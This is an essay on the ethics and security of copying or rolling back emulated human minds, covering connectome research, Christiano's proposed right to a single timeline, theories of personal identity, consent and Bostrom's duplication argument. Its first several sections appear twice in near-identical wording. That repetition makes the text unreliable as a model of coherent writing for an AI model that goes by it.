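# Unauthorised copying and rollback of emulated minds, and what a single-timeline guarantee would require

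## What does it mean to copy an emulated mind or roll it back?

An emulated mind is a particular person's mind running as software. Writers usually picture it as the product of a detailed brain scan, and call it a digital person when they want to stress that it would be somebody. No such person exists yet. If one did, she would run on a computer, and whoever controlled that computer (the host) could save a complete record of her state, known as a snapshot. The host could copy her by duplicating the snapshot and running the duplicate alongside the original. The host could also roll her back by restarting her from an older snapshot, erasing, for example, her last week. Doing either without her consent raises a moral question about what she loses, and a security question about what the host gains and whether any technical arrangement could stop the host.

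### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation of a brain matches the brain's outputs by any means. An emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's own internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may match the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. A thief who copies an emulation therefore gets whatever was in the person's head, not just their writing style.

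Mapping a brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, is the part of emulation that has gone best. Researchers slice a dead brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve cell through the stack while people correct its mistakes. The largest whole-brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

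A wiring diagram lacks some of the information needed to reproduce a working brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier map, of a female fly, into a running model. From the map they took only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. Another program had predicted the chemical type of each connection from the images, and every neuron was given the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the thresholds cell by cell. This account comes from a Russian popular-science article, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems attached the model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body, when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. Neuroscientists who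 spoke to The Verge found the evidence insufficient, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). The new male connectome set off another wave of fly videos in September, and Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. He points out that a connectome gives the number of contacts between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each.

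Mammals are much further off. Researchers have run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, 2025), but they built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't reproduce any particular mouse's cortex. The largest human brain sample that anyone has mapped down to the synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 cells that people have fully checked, out of roughly 16,000 identified in that sample.

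Brain emulation is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Nobody has yet recorded over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 report, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons expects human brain emulation in the next few decades rather than the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of "likely a few decades". These forecasts are hardly independent, since Schons and an Allen Institute scientist both worked on the 2025 report.

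### A mind as a chain of states

What a host could do with a finished emulation depends very little on the biology. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, in his 2021 essay *Secure homes for digital people*, uses a standard way of describing any long-running program. A fixed procedure C takes the current state and the latest input and produces the next state:

S[t+1] = C(S[t], input[t])

For a digital person, S[t] is everything in her mind at step t, down to a half-finished thought. The input is whatever reaches her from outside at that step, such as a sound or a message. (C also produces an output at each step, which is what she says or does.)

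In the formula, C is deterministic, so the same state with the same input always gives the same next state. Any random numbers the program uses count as part of the input. The state does not record how many times it has been run, so a person in state S[t] cannot find out by introspection whether she is the first to continue from that state or the thousandth.

Suppose an emulated woman, Ana, has just woken and is in state 1. Her sister's "good morning" moves her to state 2. An invitation to dinner moves her to state 3, and the dinner itself moves her to state 4. If her sister had told her at state 2 that their father was ill, she would have gone to state 5 instead.

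| Operation | What the host does | Steps the computer carries out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Stops Ana at 3, keeps the record, continues later | 1→2→3, a gap, 3→4 |
| Deleting | Stops Ana at 3 and destroys every record of her | 1→2→3 |
| Copying | Duplicates the record of state 2 without running the duplicate | None beyond 1→2 |
| Forking | Runs one copy of state 2 on the invitation and another on the bad news | 1→2, then both 2→3→4 and 2→5 |
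| Rollback | Stops Ana at 4 and loads state 2 again | 1→2→3→4, then back to 2 |
| Exact re-run | Loads state 2 again and repeats the invitation and the dinner | 1→2→3→4, then 2→3→4 again |

Copying alone changes nothing for Ana. She does not notice the host saving state 2, and the saved file does not think. But the host needs that file to fork her, roll her back or re-run her exactly. It usually cannot work out state 2 from state 4, because many different earlier states could have led to state 4.

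Now suppose the host rolls Ana back from state 4 to state 2 and then gives her the bad news, which moves her to state 5. The computer has carried out the steps 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 2→5, the same steps as in the fork. A host with only one processor might well carry out the fork in this order, running the first copy as far as state 4, switching it off, and then starting the second. A rollback followed by new input is therefore a fork in which the host has stopped the first branch. If the host kept a record of state 4, it can restart that branch.

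A rule against running two Anas at once would not cover the rollback, because there were never two at the same time. The host continued state 2 in two different ways. But in an exact re-run, state 2 leads to state 3 both times, so there is no second branch. The formula does not determine whether the repeated dinner is a second experience for somebody or only the same calculation over again.

### Would there be anyone to wrong?

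Copying Ana, an emulated mind, can wrong her only if she is a subject and not just a running program. The usual premise is that a faithful emulation would be conscious, meaning that it would have subjective experiences. Chalmers (2014) defends this premise in *Mind Uploading* with a thought experiment about gradually replacing a brain.

If tiny machines replaced a woman's neurons one at a time with computational parts that responded to every input just as the neurons did, her behaviour would not change, because each part would affect its neighbours exactly as the old neuron had. If she called herself conscious at the start, she would still do so once her whole brain was a computation. Her consciousness would have vanished at a single replacement, faded over many, or stayed. If it vanished at a single replacement, that replacement could be divided into ten smaller ones, and those divided again,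 until either the loss became a fade or all of her experience depended on one minute component, which Chalmers considers extremely unlikely. If it faded, then at some stage she would have lost, say, all colour from her experience while insisting, and seeming to believe, that nothing was different. Chalmers also finds it implausible that she could be conscious and so badly wrong about her own consciousness, and concludes that consciousness stays throughout.

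Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can be conscious. On their view, the digital Ana is not conscious, so copying her does not wrong her. Chalmers replies that we don't know how neurons produce consciousness either, and that we know of no principled difference that would let neurons produce it but not silicon. This shifts the burden of proof, but I doubt it would persuade a committed opponent.

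## What does it mean to copy an emulated mind or roll it back?

An emulated mind is a particular person's mind running as software, usually imagined as the product of a detailed brain scan. Writers who want to stress that the result would be somebody call it a digital person. No such person exists yet. If one did, whoever controlled the computer she ran on (the host) could save a complete record of her state, known as a snapshot, as operators can with any program. The host could copy her by running a duplicate alongside the original, or roll her back by discarding her last week and restarting her from an older snapshot. Doing either without her consent raises a moral question about what she loses, and a security question about what the host gains and whether any technical arrangement could prevent the copying or rollback.

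### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation of a brain matches the brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may capture the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. Someone who copied an emulation without permission would therefore get whatever was in the person's head, not just their writing style.

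The most successful part of brain emulation so far has been mapping a brain's wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers slice a dead brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve cell through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The largest whole-brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

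A wiring diagram leaves out information needed to emulate a brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier map, of a female fly, into a running model. From the map they took only which cells connect and how many contacts they share. Another program had predicted the chemical type of each connection from the images, and every neuron got the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the thresholds cell by cell. This account comes from a Russian popular-science article, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems attached the model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body, when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. Neuroscientists who spoke to The Verge found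 the evidence too thin, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). After the new male connectome prompted more fly videos in September, Mineault (2026) answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. He points out that a connectome gives the number of contacts between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each.

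Emulating a mammal is much further off. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* (2025) describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, which researchers ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They assembled it from databases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy any individual mouse's cortex. The largest sample of human brain mapped down to the synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

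Brain emulation is held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Nobody has yet recorded over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same report, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons expects human brain emulation in the next few decades, not the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of "likely a few decades". These forecasts are hardly independent, since Schons and an Allen Institute scientist both worked on the 2025 report.

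### A mind as a chain of states

What a host could do with a finished emulation depends very little on the biology. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, in his 2021 essay *Secure homes for digital people*, uses a standard way of describing any long-running program. A fixed procedure C takes the current state and the latest input and produces the next state:

S[t+1] = C(S[t], input[t])

For a digital person, S[t] is everything in her mind at step t, down to a half-finished thought. The input is whatever reaches her from outside at that step, such as a sound or a message. (C also produces an output at each step, which is what she says or does.)

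C is deterministic, so the same state with the same input always gives the same next state. Any random numbers the program uses count as part of the input. The state holds no record of how many times it has been run, so a person in state S[t] cannot tell by introspection whether she is the first to continue from that state or the thousandth.

Take an emulated woman, Ana, and five of her states. In state 1 she has just woken. Her sister says good morning, and Ana moves to state 2. An invitation to dinner takes her from state 2 to state 3, and the dinner takes her from state 3 to state 4. If her sister had told her at state 2 that their father was ill, Ana would have gone to state 5 instead.

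| Operation | What the host does | Steps the computer carries out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Stops Ana at 3, keeps the record, continues later | 1→2→3, a gap, 3→4 |
| Deleting | Stops Ana at 3 and destroys every record of her | 1→2→3 |
| Copying | Duplicates the record of state 2 without running the duplicate | None beyond 1→2 |
| Forking | Runs one copy of state 2 on the invitation and another on the bad news | 1→2, then both 2→3→4 and 2→5 |
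| Rollback | Stops Ana at 4 and loads state 2 again | 1→2→3→4, then back to 2 |
| Exact re-run | Loads state 2 again and repeats the invitation and the dinner | 1→2→3→4, then 2→3→4 again |

Copying alone changes nothing for Ana. She does not notice the host saving state 2, and the saved file does not think. But forking, rollback and exact re-runs all depend on that file. The host usually cannot work backwards from state 4 to state 2, because many different earlier states could have led to state 4, so without a snapshot it has no earlier state to restore.

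Suppose that the host rolls Ana back from state 4 to state 2 and then gives her the bad news. She moves to state 5. The computer has carried out the steps 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 2→5, which are the same steps as in the fork. A host with only one processor might well carry out the fork in this order, running the first copy as far as state 4, switching it off, and then starting the second. A rollback followed by new input is therefore a fork in which the host has stopped the first branch. If the host kept a record of state 4, it can restart that branch.

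A ban on running two Anas at once would not cover the rollback, because there were never two at the same time. The host continued state 2 in two different ways. An exact re-run, by contrast, creates no second branch, because state 2 leads to state 3 both times. We cannot tell from the formula whether the repeated dinner is a second experience for somebody or only the same calculation over again.

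### Would there be anyone to wrong?

Copying Ana can wrong her only if the emulation is someone who can be wronged. The usual premise is that a faithful emulation would be conscious, meaning that it would feel like something to be her. Chalmers defends this premise in *Mind Uploading* (2014) with a thought experiment about gradual replacement.

Chalmers considers a case in which tiny machines replace a woman's neurons one at a time with computational parts that respond to every input just as the neurons did. Her behaviour cannot change, because each part affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. If she called herself conscious at the start, she still does when her whole brain is a computation. Her consciousness either vanished at a single replacement, faded over many, or stayed. If it vanished at a single replacement, that replacement could be divided into smaller and smaller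 steps. Either the loss would then turn into a fade, or all of her experience would depend on one minute component, which Chalmers considers extremely unlikely. If it faded, then at some stage she would have lost, say, all colour from her experience while insisting, and seeming to believe, that nothing was different. Chalmers also finds it implausible that she could be conscious and so wrong about her own consciousness, and concludes that consciousness most probably stays throughout.

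Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. On their view, the digital Ana is not conscious, so copying her does not wrong her. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, and that we know of no principled difference between neurons and silicon that would let one do it and not the other. A committed opponent can still reject the step about fading. Perhaps someone who loses consciousness during the replacement also loses real beliefs, leaving a machine that produces the same sentences but has no beliefs to be mistaken about. Chalmers grants that this is logically possible. His argument makes the biological view harder to hold, especially for someone whose friends have half-replaced brains, but does not refute it.

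Chalmers's argument also applies only to perfect functional duplicates whose parts a computer can reproduce. Phonandroid reports that Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, has claimed that his virtual fly has a limited consciousness. The argument does not support that claim, because the fly model gives every neuron the same threshold and so duplicates none of them.

Knight (2020) raises a quite different objection, based on physics, in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*. He argues that nobody can copy a conscious state or return one to an earlier point, and treats the two as a single problem because resetting a state amounts to copying it at a later time. He begins by assuming the opposite, that a person's conscious state depends on some physical state which someone could reproduce. Since software can run on more than one computer, a scientist could then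 upload a man to two computers and give each different stimuli, which raises the question of whether the man would experience both. One could rule that only the first copy counts. But if the copies are created so far apart that light could not travel from one event to the other in time, special relativity makes their order depend on the observer, so there is no observer-independent fact about which came first. Knight uses problems of this kind to derive a contradiction, and rejects the assumption.

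Knight's argument depends largely on his definition of a conscious state, which includes identity, so that two people can never share one. Someone who thinks that a forked Ana becomes two women with a common past will reject that definition and see no contradiction. Knight replies that if identity can split like this, then nothing physical carried *Ana's* consciousness to the copy, and his conclusion still stands. Perhaps it does, but in this form it protects nobody, because there could still be a second woman on the host's machine who remembers Ana's life and can suffer, whether or not she is the same person as Ana. The conclusion would remove the problem only if it were strengthened to the claim that, because anyone can copy software, no software is ever conscious.

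### From Witham's question to Christiano's right

People interested in cryptography were discussing unauthorised copying long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. On 1 June 1993, Steve Witham posted a short message to two internet mailing lists, one for extropians, who hoped technology would lift the limits of human life, and one for cypherpunks, who wanted to defend privacy with cryptography. In *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, Witham (1993) asked whether a process running in a computer could ever verify that it had privacy, and how someone about to be uploaded could provide for it. He assumed strong public-key cryptography, truly tamper-proof computers and operating systems with proven isolation between processes. Even with these, he found it a tough question whether you could stop "the bad guys from copying you" and torturing information out of the copy, or be secure even if they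 did.

Readers need three terms from cryptography to follow any answer. A cryptographic key is a string of digits, often secret, that controls an operation such as scrambling or unscrambling a message. A hash is a short string that a computer derives from data of any length, so that nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with a matching public key.

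These tools are good at proving where something came from. If a trusted party signs the snapshot of Ana's state 2, the signature proves that nobody has altered the file since. It does not prove that state 2 is her latest state, because the signature stays valid after she moves on to state 4.

Witham worried that copying a mind could be a way to get at its secrets, and he did not raise rollback. Twenty-eight years later, Christiano discussed copying and rollback together in *Secure homes for digital people*. He points readers to *Lena*, a short story by qntm, but does not mention Witham, so he may well have come to the question independently. He wants a digital person to have control over her own surroundings and sensations, and also "the right to a single timeline", which would bar everyone else from making "a second copy of me without my permission" and from acting to "revert me to a previous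 state". The permission clause applies only to copying, but he refers elsewhere in the essay to "unauthorized rewinding", so presumably a person could agree to either. He also wants her to be able to fork on purpose by giving specific permission for a second copy, though she could not force anyone to run it.

For Ana, this means that state 2 may lead to state 3 or state 5, but to both only if she has agreed. Keeping her state secret is not enough to guarantee this, because a host who cannot read the sealed file can still save it, run her forward to state 4, and load the file again.

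## What is wrong with copying someone without consent?

Suppose the host saves Ana at state 2, just after her sister's good morning, and sells the file to a firm. The firm runs the file on its own machine and puts the copy to work answering letters. Ana goes to dinner and never learns of it. The copy remembers the same good morning but finds herself among strangers, doing a job she never agreed to, so she has an obvious complaint. Ana has one too, because strangers now hold everything that was in her head. So does her sister, if the firm gets the copy to call her.

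Christiano's proposed right to a single timeline would forbid all of this. It is harder to say exactly whom the firm has wronged, and how, partly because philosophers disagree about who the copy is.

### Who is the copy?

Chalmers imagines that someone scans Dave's brain without damaging it, which leads to two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. BioDave will naturally regard himself as Dave and DigiDave as a branch-line copy. Chalmers thinks it natural to hold that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave has some rights but no claim to either.

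Even if DigiDave's mind is exactly like Dave's, that doesn't make him Dave. A twin who matched Dave molecule for molecule would have the same conscious states, but killing Dave would still end Dave's life. Something besides resemblance has to connect a person to his later self, and the main theories of identity disagree about what it is.

On biological theories, a person survives only if his brain or his living body does. DigiDave is then somebody new who seems to remember Dave's childhood. Such a theory is hard to apply to Ana, who has no living body. The nearest equivalent would tie her survival to the particular machine she runs on, so a host who moved her to a newer computer would kill her.

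Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues against the bodily view with a story in which aliens, to protect us from lethal radiation, vaporise every sleeping human each night and leave an exact duplicate in the bed. If we found this out, he thinks, hardly anyone would conclude that they had been born that morning and that the children in the next room were not theirs. He admits that a determined defender of the bodily view can accept those conclusions.

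Psychological theories of personal identity require continuity of memory, character and intention. DigiDave and BioDave both have that, but they cannot both be Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, and they can be in different places doing different things. Some philosophers therefore add a rule that identity never branches. Under the strictest version, nobody survives branching. The firm would then end Ana's existence by starting the file, even though a woman with all her memories went to dinner that evening and noticed no change.

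Closest-continuer theories avoid this result in most cases. On these theories, a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, so Dave survives as BioDave if BioDave exists, and as DigiDave if the scan destroyed the brain. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else. The theories also have trouble with ties. If the host pauses Ana and starts two copies of her file at the same moment on two identical machines, neither copy is more closely related to her than the other.

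Derek Parfit rejected the assumption that identity is what we should care about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he considered a person whose brain hemispheres go into two different bodies. The original person is identical to neither of the resulting people, but he has the relation to each of them that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. Chalmers points out that we could likewise say Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. He thinks this is the best reply for someone who hopes to survive uploading, though it leaves an uncomfortable question about whether DigiDave should then have the same rights as BioDave.

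David Lewis, in a 1976 paper on survival and identity, kept identity in his account of survival but changed how people are counted. On his account, two people can share a stretch of life before they diverge, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they divide. There were therefore already two Daves before the scan, with the same body and the same thoughts. Oddly, this means that the number of people who exist on Monday can depend on whether a technician makes a copy on Tuesday.

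Walker's own answer borrows Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. *Hamlet* is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Walker proposes that "the same person" can likewise mean the same type or the same token. BioDave is the same type and the same token as Dave, while DigiDave is only the same type. This explains why BioDave seems to have the better claim to be Dave, and why Dave might still get some comfort from knowing that DigiDave will outlive him.

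The comparison works best at the moment the copy wakes. Two copies of *Hamlet* stay word for word the same, but after a week of answering letters, the firm's copy has memories that Ana lacks. Walker sets this problem aside by focusing on the moment of waking.

| View of identity | Who the firm's copy is | What this adds to the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological or bodily | A new person | Nothing for Ana, who goes on as before |
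| Psychological, with no branching | A new person, and so is the woman who goes to dinner | The copying ended Ana's life |
| Closest continuer | A new person | Nothing for Ana, except in a tie, when she does not survive |
| Parfit | Someone in whom Ana has what matters in survival | Before the copying, Ana had a selfish reason to fear what the firm would do |
| Lewis | One of two women who had shared a life until then | A woman who grew up as Ana now belongs to the firm |
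| Walker | A second token of the Ana type | Someone else decides how that type goes on living |

The copying itself is fatal only under a rule against branching or in a tie. This is probably a reason to doubt the rule, since nobody at Ana's dinner could find any sign that she had died. Parfit's view has a more believable consequence. If Ana learned at state 2 that the firm would start a copy in an hour and mistreat it, she would have as much reason for dread as if she expected to be mistreated herself. Once the hour had passed, the copy would still have reason to fear for itself, though the woman at home no longer would.

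### Choosing without knowing

Philosophers have not settled on any of these views. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological one, and 12 per cent the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds him elsewhere from new matter, though not about uploading. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Chalmers inclines towards survival when a scan destroys the brain, but says he would hesitate before having it done.

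The philosopher Nicholas Agar based an argument against uploading on this kind of doubt. Walker cites him in connection with John Searle, who held that a computer cannot consciously think merely by running a program. Agar's argument requires only a real chance that Searle is right, and it resembles Pascal's wager about believing in God. If Searle is right, a person whose brain is scanned and destroyed dies and is replaced by an unconscious machine. If Searle is wrong, the person gains a longer life and a better mind, but by the time uploading is possible, medicine will probably offer a good part of those benefits to people who keep their bodies. Agar concludes that a prudent person should refuse, because the possible loss is much greater than the possible gain. Neil Levy has replied that Agar overestimates the chance of failure and underestimates the benefits of a successful upload.

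Agar's argument concerns a scan that destroys the brain. It has less force against a scan that leaves Dave alive, and almost none for Ana, who is already software and has taken the gamble. It does matter for consent. A company might defend copying people without asking them by claiming that any sensible person would have agreed. If Agar is even roughly right about the odds, a sensible person could well have refused, so the company would have to ask. (And if Searle is right, the copy has no complaint at all, because nobody is there to make one.)

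### How people judge a man who splits

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people would refuse to say that one person is in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* with 100 American adults recruited online. Each participant read a story about Derek, who has a teletransporter in his house on Earth. In one version, he uses it to visit his wife on Venus, and she happily greets the man who steps out. In the other, he also wants to visit his mother on Mars, and a man steps out on each planet. Derek's house is empty afterwards in both versions.

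Of the participants who read about two arrivals, 70 per cent answered that Derek had hugged both his wife and his mother. When Weaver and Turri then asked where Derek was, 56 per cent ticked both Venus and Mars. Only one participant who read about a single arrival ticked both.

Science fiction might have made readers relaxed about teletransporters, so the second experiment used a story about surgery instead. Doctors grew two new bodies for Derek and put half of his brain into each. This time 73 per cent said he had hugged both women. Weaver and Turri report that the pattern also held in further experiments when the two men lived apart for up to a week or underwent quite different bodily changes.

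These answers may not express a belief about identity in the philosopher's sense. The gap between 70 and 56 per cent means that some people put Derek in both hugs but not on both planets. *One—But Not the Same*, a paper on what such studies measure, notes that we can doubt whether an old man is "the same person" he was as a boy while using a single "he" for both, so "the same person" has more than one sense. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, many philosophers now distrust judgements about these cases altogether, because the judgements look inconsistent and may come from cognitive biases.

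Derek's situation also differs from Ana's. He chose to make both trips, and no original stayed behind to compete with the two arrivals. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about whether copying Ana wrongs her. They do suggest that her sister might accept the firm's copy as Ana even after hearing the whole story, which would make the copy more useful to the firm.

### Wrongs that remain whoever the copy is

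The short story *Lena*, by qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article from the future about MMAcevedo, a scan of Miguel Acevedo's brain and the first brain scan to be run successfully. Acevedo agreed to the scan, but courts later decide that he has no right to restrict what others do with it. Because the emulated man wakes up willing to work, people copy him and put him to work on an enormous scale. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, says the story follows the scan from its rise in 2031 to its overuse and eventual obsolescence, and that qntm meant it to be about dehumanisation and automation. The story's title refers to a photograph of a woman called Lena, which engineers shared for decades as a test image for image processing.

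The story keeps the articles' neutral tone, so readers have to supply the objections themselves. Most of these objections don't depend on a theory of identity. A miserable copy of Acevedo suffers whether he is Acevedo, a second token of Acevedo or a complete stranger. Forcing him to work is also wrong in each case, since being a new person would not make it acceptable to enslave him.

The copies' willingness doesn't justify running them, because the user chose a file that records a man on a day when he was excited about the project and ready to cooperate. Each copy starts with that eagerness and knows nothing of what has happened to the others. Acevedo's original consent doesn't settle the matter either. He agreed to let researchers scan him, not to let anyone run him for any purpose, and in the story he comes to wish that people would delete every copy.

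Acevedo would have a complaint even if every copy lived happily. Whoever runs a copy can question it, and it knows what he knew, including things he had told nobody. A user who can also restart the copy after each refusal has much stronger ways of getting answers. Copying exposes other people too. If Ana's sister once told her about an affair, the firm now has access to that, although nobody scanned the sister.

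A copy can also be used to impersonate Ana whether or not it is the same person as her. An ordinary impostor has to lie and may get details wrong, such as the name of the family dog. The firm's copy can phone Ana's sister, sincerely say "it's me" and answer any question about their childhood that Ana could. If Ana's mind stores the secret key for her digital signature, the copy can sign documents too. Even if Lewis is right and the woman on the phone really did grow up with the sister, the sister doesn't know that a firm controls the line, chose the topic and can switch the woman off.

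Identity matters again when a court has to decide who is responsible for what a copy does. Walker argues that a society would do better to treat an exact replica as the same person. He imagines two enemies, McCoy and Hatfield, and a replicating machine that destroys the body it scans. If the law tied identity to the body, McCoy could kill Hatfield and then step into the machine. The replica would legally be a newborn, innocent of the murder, but McCoy, who ties identity to psychological continuity, would expect to go on living as the replica. A law based on psychological continuity would remove this incentive to kill by holding the replica responsible for the murder.

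Walker's rule suits people who replicate themselves on purpose, but it would be unjust if applied to unauthorised copies. If the firm's copy commits a fraud next month, a court that treated her as Ana could punish the woman at home for something she neither did nor knew about. A better rule would depend on whether the crime came before the copying, because both women remember a theft that Ana committed at state 1, but only the copy committed the fraud.

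### "Otherwise she would not exist"

The firm's lawyer can argue that it is hard to see how the copy is a victim. Suppose the firm treats her well, with interesting letters, short hours and good company, and her life is on the whole worth living. If the firm had asked Ana's permission and accepted her refusal, the copy would never have existed, so the firm has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

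Parfit, who was thinking about births, called this the non-identity problem. A girl of fourteen who has a child now gives it a poor start in life, but if she waits ten years she will have a different child, so waiting would not have been better for the first one. In 1982 Gregory Kavka described a case closer to Ana's, in which a rich man pays a couple who had not planned to have children to conceive one and hand it over as his slave. The child's life will be restricted but better than no life.

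Nearly everyone thinks that Kavka's couple do wrong. If so, an act can wrong a person without making her worse off. A plausible explanation is that people have claims on one another, such as the claim not to be property, that do not depend on how much good or bad their lives contain. Some philosophers would instead say that the couple have done something bad without wronging the child.

The lawyer's reply also concerns only the decision to start the copy. Once she is running, the firm decides each day whether to let her leave. She exists either way and is worse off if it keeps her, so the reply does not justify any day of forced work.

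Copying also differs from ordinary birth in a way that weakens the reply. No newborn has refused to be born, but if Ana told the host on Sunday that nobody was to copy her, the copy remembers saying so and very likely still agrees. She can complain that the firm overrode what she regards as her own decision. Deleting the copy would not put this right, since she may very much want to continue even though she objected to being started. Even if her employers are kind, she has lost her home and her sister, who still has the original Ana.

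Finally, the lawyer has to assume that the copy is somebody new. On Parfit's own account of survival, whether the copy is somebody new matters less than it seems to. Ana at state 2 had a stake in the copy's future much like her stake in her own, so we can ask whether the firm gave her a good future. But the lawyer could reply that Ana now has two decent futures instead of one. In that case the firm may have done her a favour, even though she had refused it.

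The reply is strongest when nobody has refused anything. Suppose Ana has never thought about being copied, the copy is glad to be alive and free to leave, and the host has told everyone concerned and exposed no secrets. Only Ana still has a complaint, which is that somebody else decided whether there should be another person with her past. People would vary widely in how much they minded that.

### Pain that only repeats

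A host who never lets the copy diverge has a different defence. He might run Ana on two machines at once and give both exactly the same inputs, so that they pass through the same states at the same time. If she has a toothache, it is not obvious that running her twice doubles the amount of pain.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, uses "Duplication" for the claim that two brains in identical states would produce two streams of experience, and "Unification" for the claim that they would produce one experience with two physical bases. He treats the number of persons as a separate question, since one person might conceivably have two identical experiences at once.

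Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is about pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no additional agony, so suffering would be no reason to object to the copying. Torturing someone would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if a brain in exactly the same state already existed somewhere. Based on the evidence he had, Bostrom thought the universe was probably infinite, with random processes that would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, every possible pain and pleasure would then occur whatever we did, and nobody could ever cause one.

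He has a similar argument about evidence. In a universe that large, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation and get 3.1 kelvin when the true figure is 2.7. We trust our own reading because correct readings are far more common than wrong ones. But if identical experiences count only once, correct readings no longer outnumber the wrong ones.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only author Bostrom found who had explicitly defended Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. A surgeon swaps matching pieces between them, one small pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were the brain on the left, you did not move at any moment, yet you have ended up on the right. Zuboff inferred that you had been on both sides from the start, and went on to conclude that there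 is only one person in all conscious life. Bostrom answers that the story is about where a person is. Two working brains exist at every moment of the operation, and he sees no reason to deny that each has its own experience.

In an April 2008 mailing list discussion of the paper, someone signing himself Bruno called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". He argued that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. He has a point, in that a theory can be true even if its truth would be awful. But Bostrom suggests that saying there are two experiences partly means that we should count them twice in ethics and in weighing evidence. And if it matters morally how common a painful history is, we are already counting repetitions, which is close to conceding Duplication.

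If there are two experiences, there must be some point at which one became two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires and slices every wire lengthways. He argues that one experience becomes two when he inserts insulation between the halves. Before that, if something blocked one half of a wire, the current would flow round through the other half. Afterwards, each half can respond to its own inputs. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of the wires changes nothing, and neither does moving the insulated halves apart, because they already work independently. By the same reasoning, a computer with every component doubled runs only one mind if each pair's outputs join before the next pair. Bostrom also argues that if the insulation leaks at random, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences.

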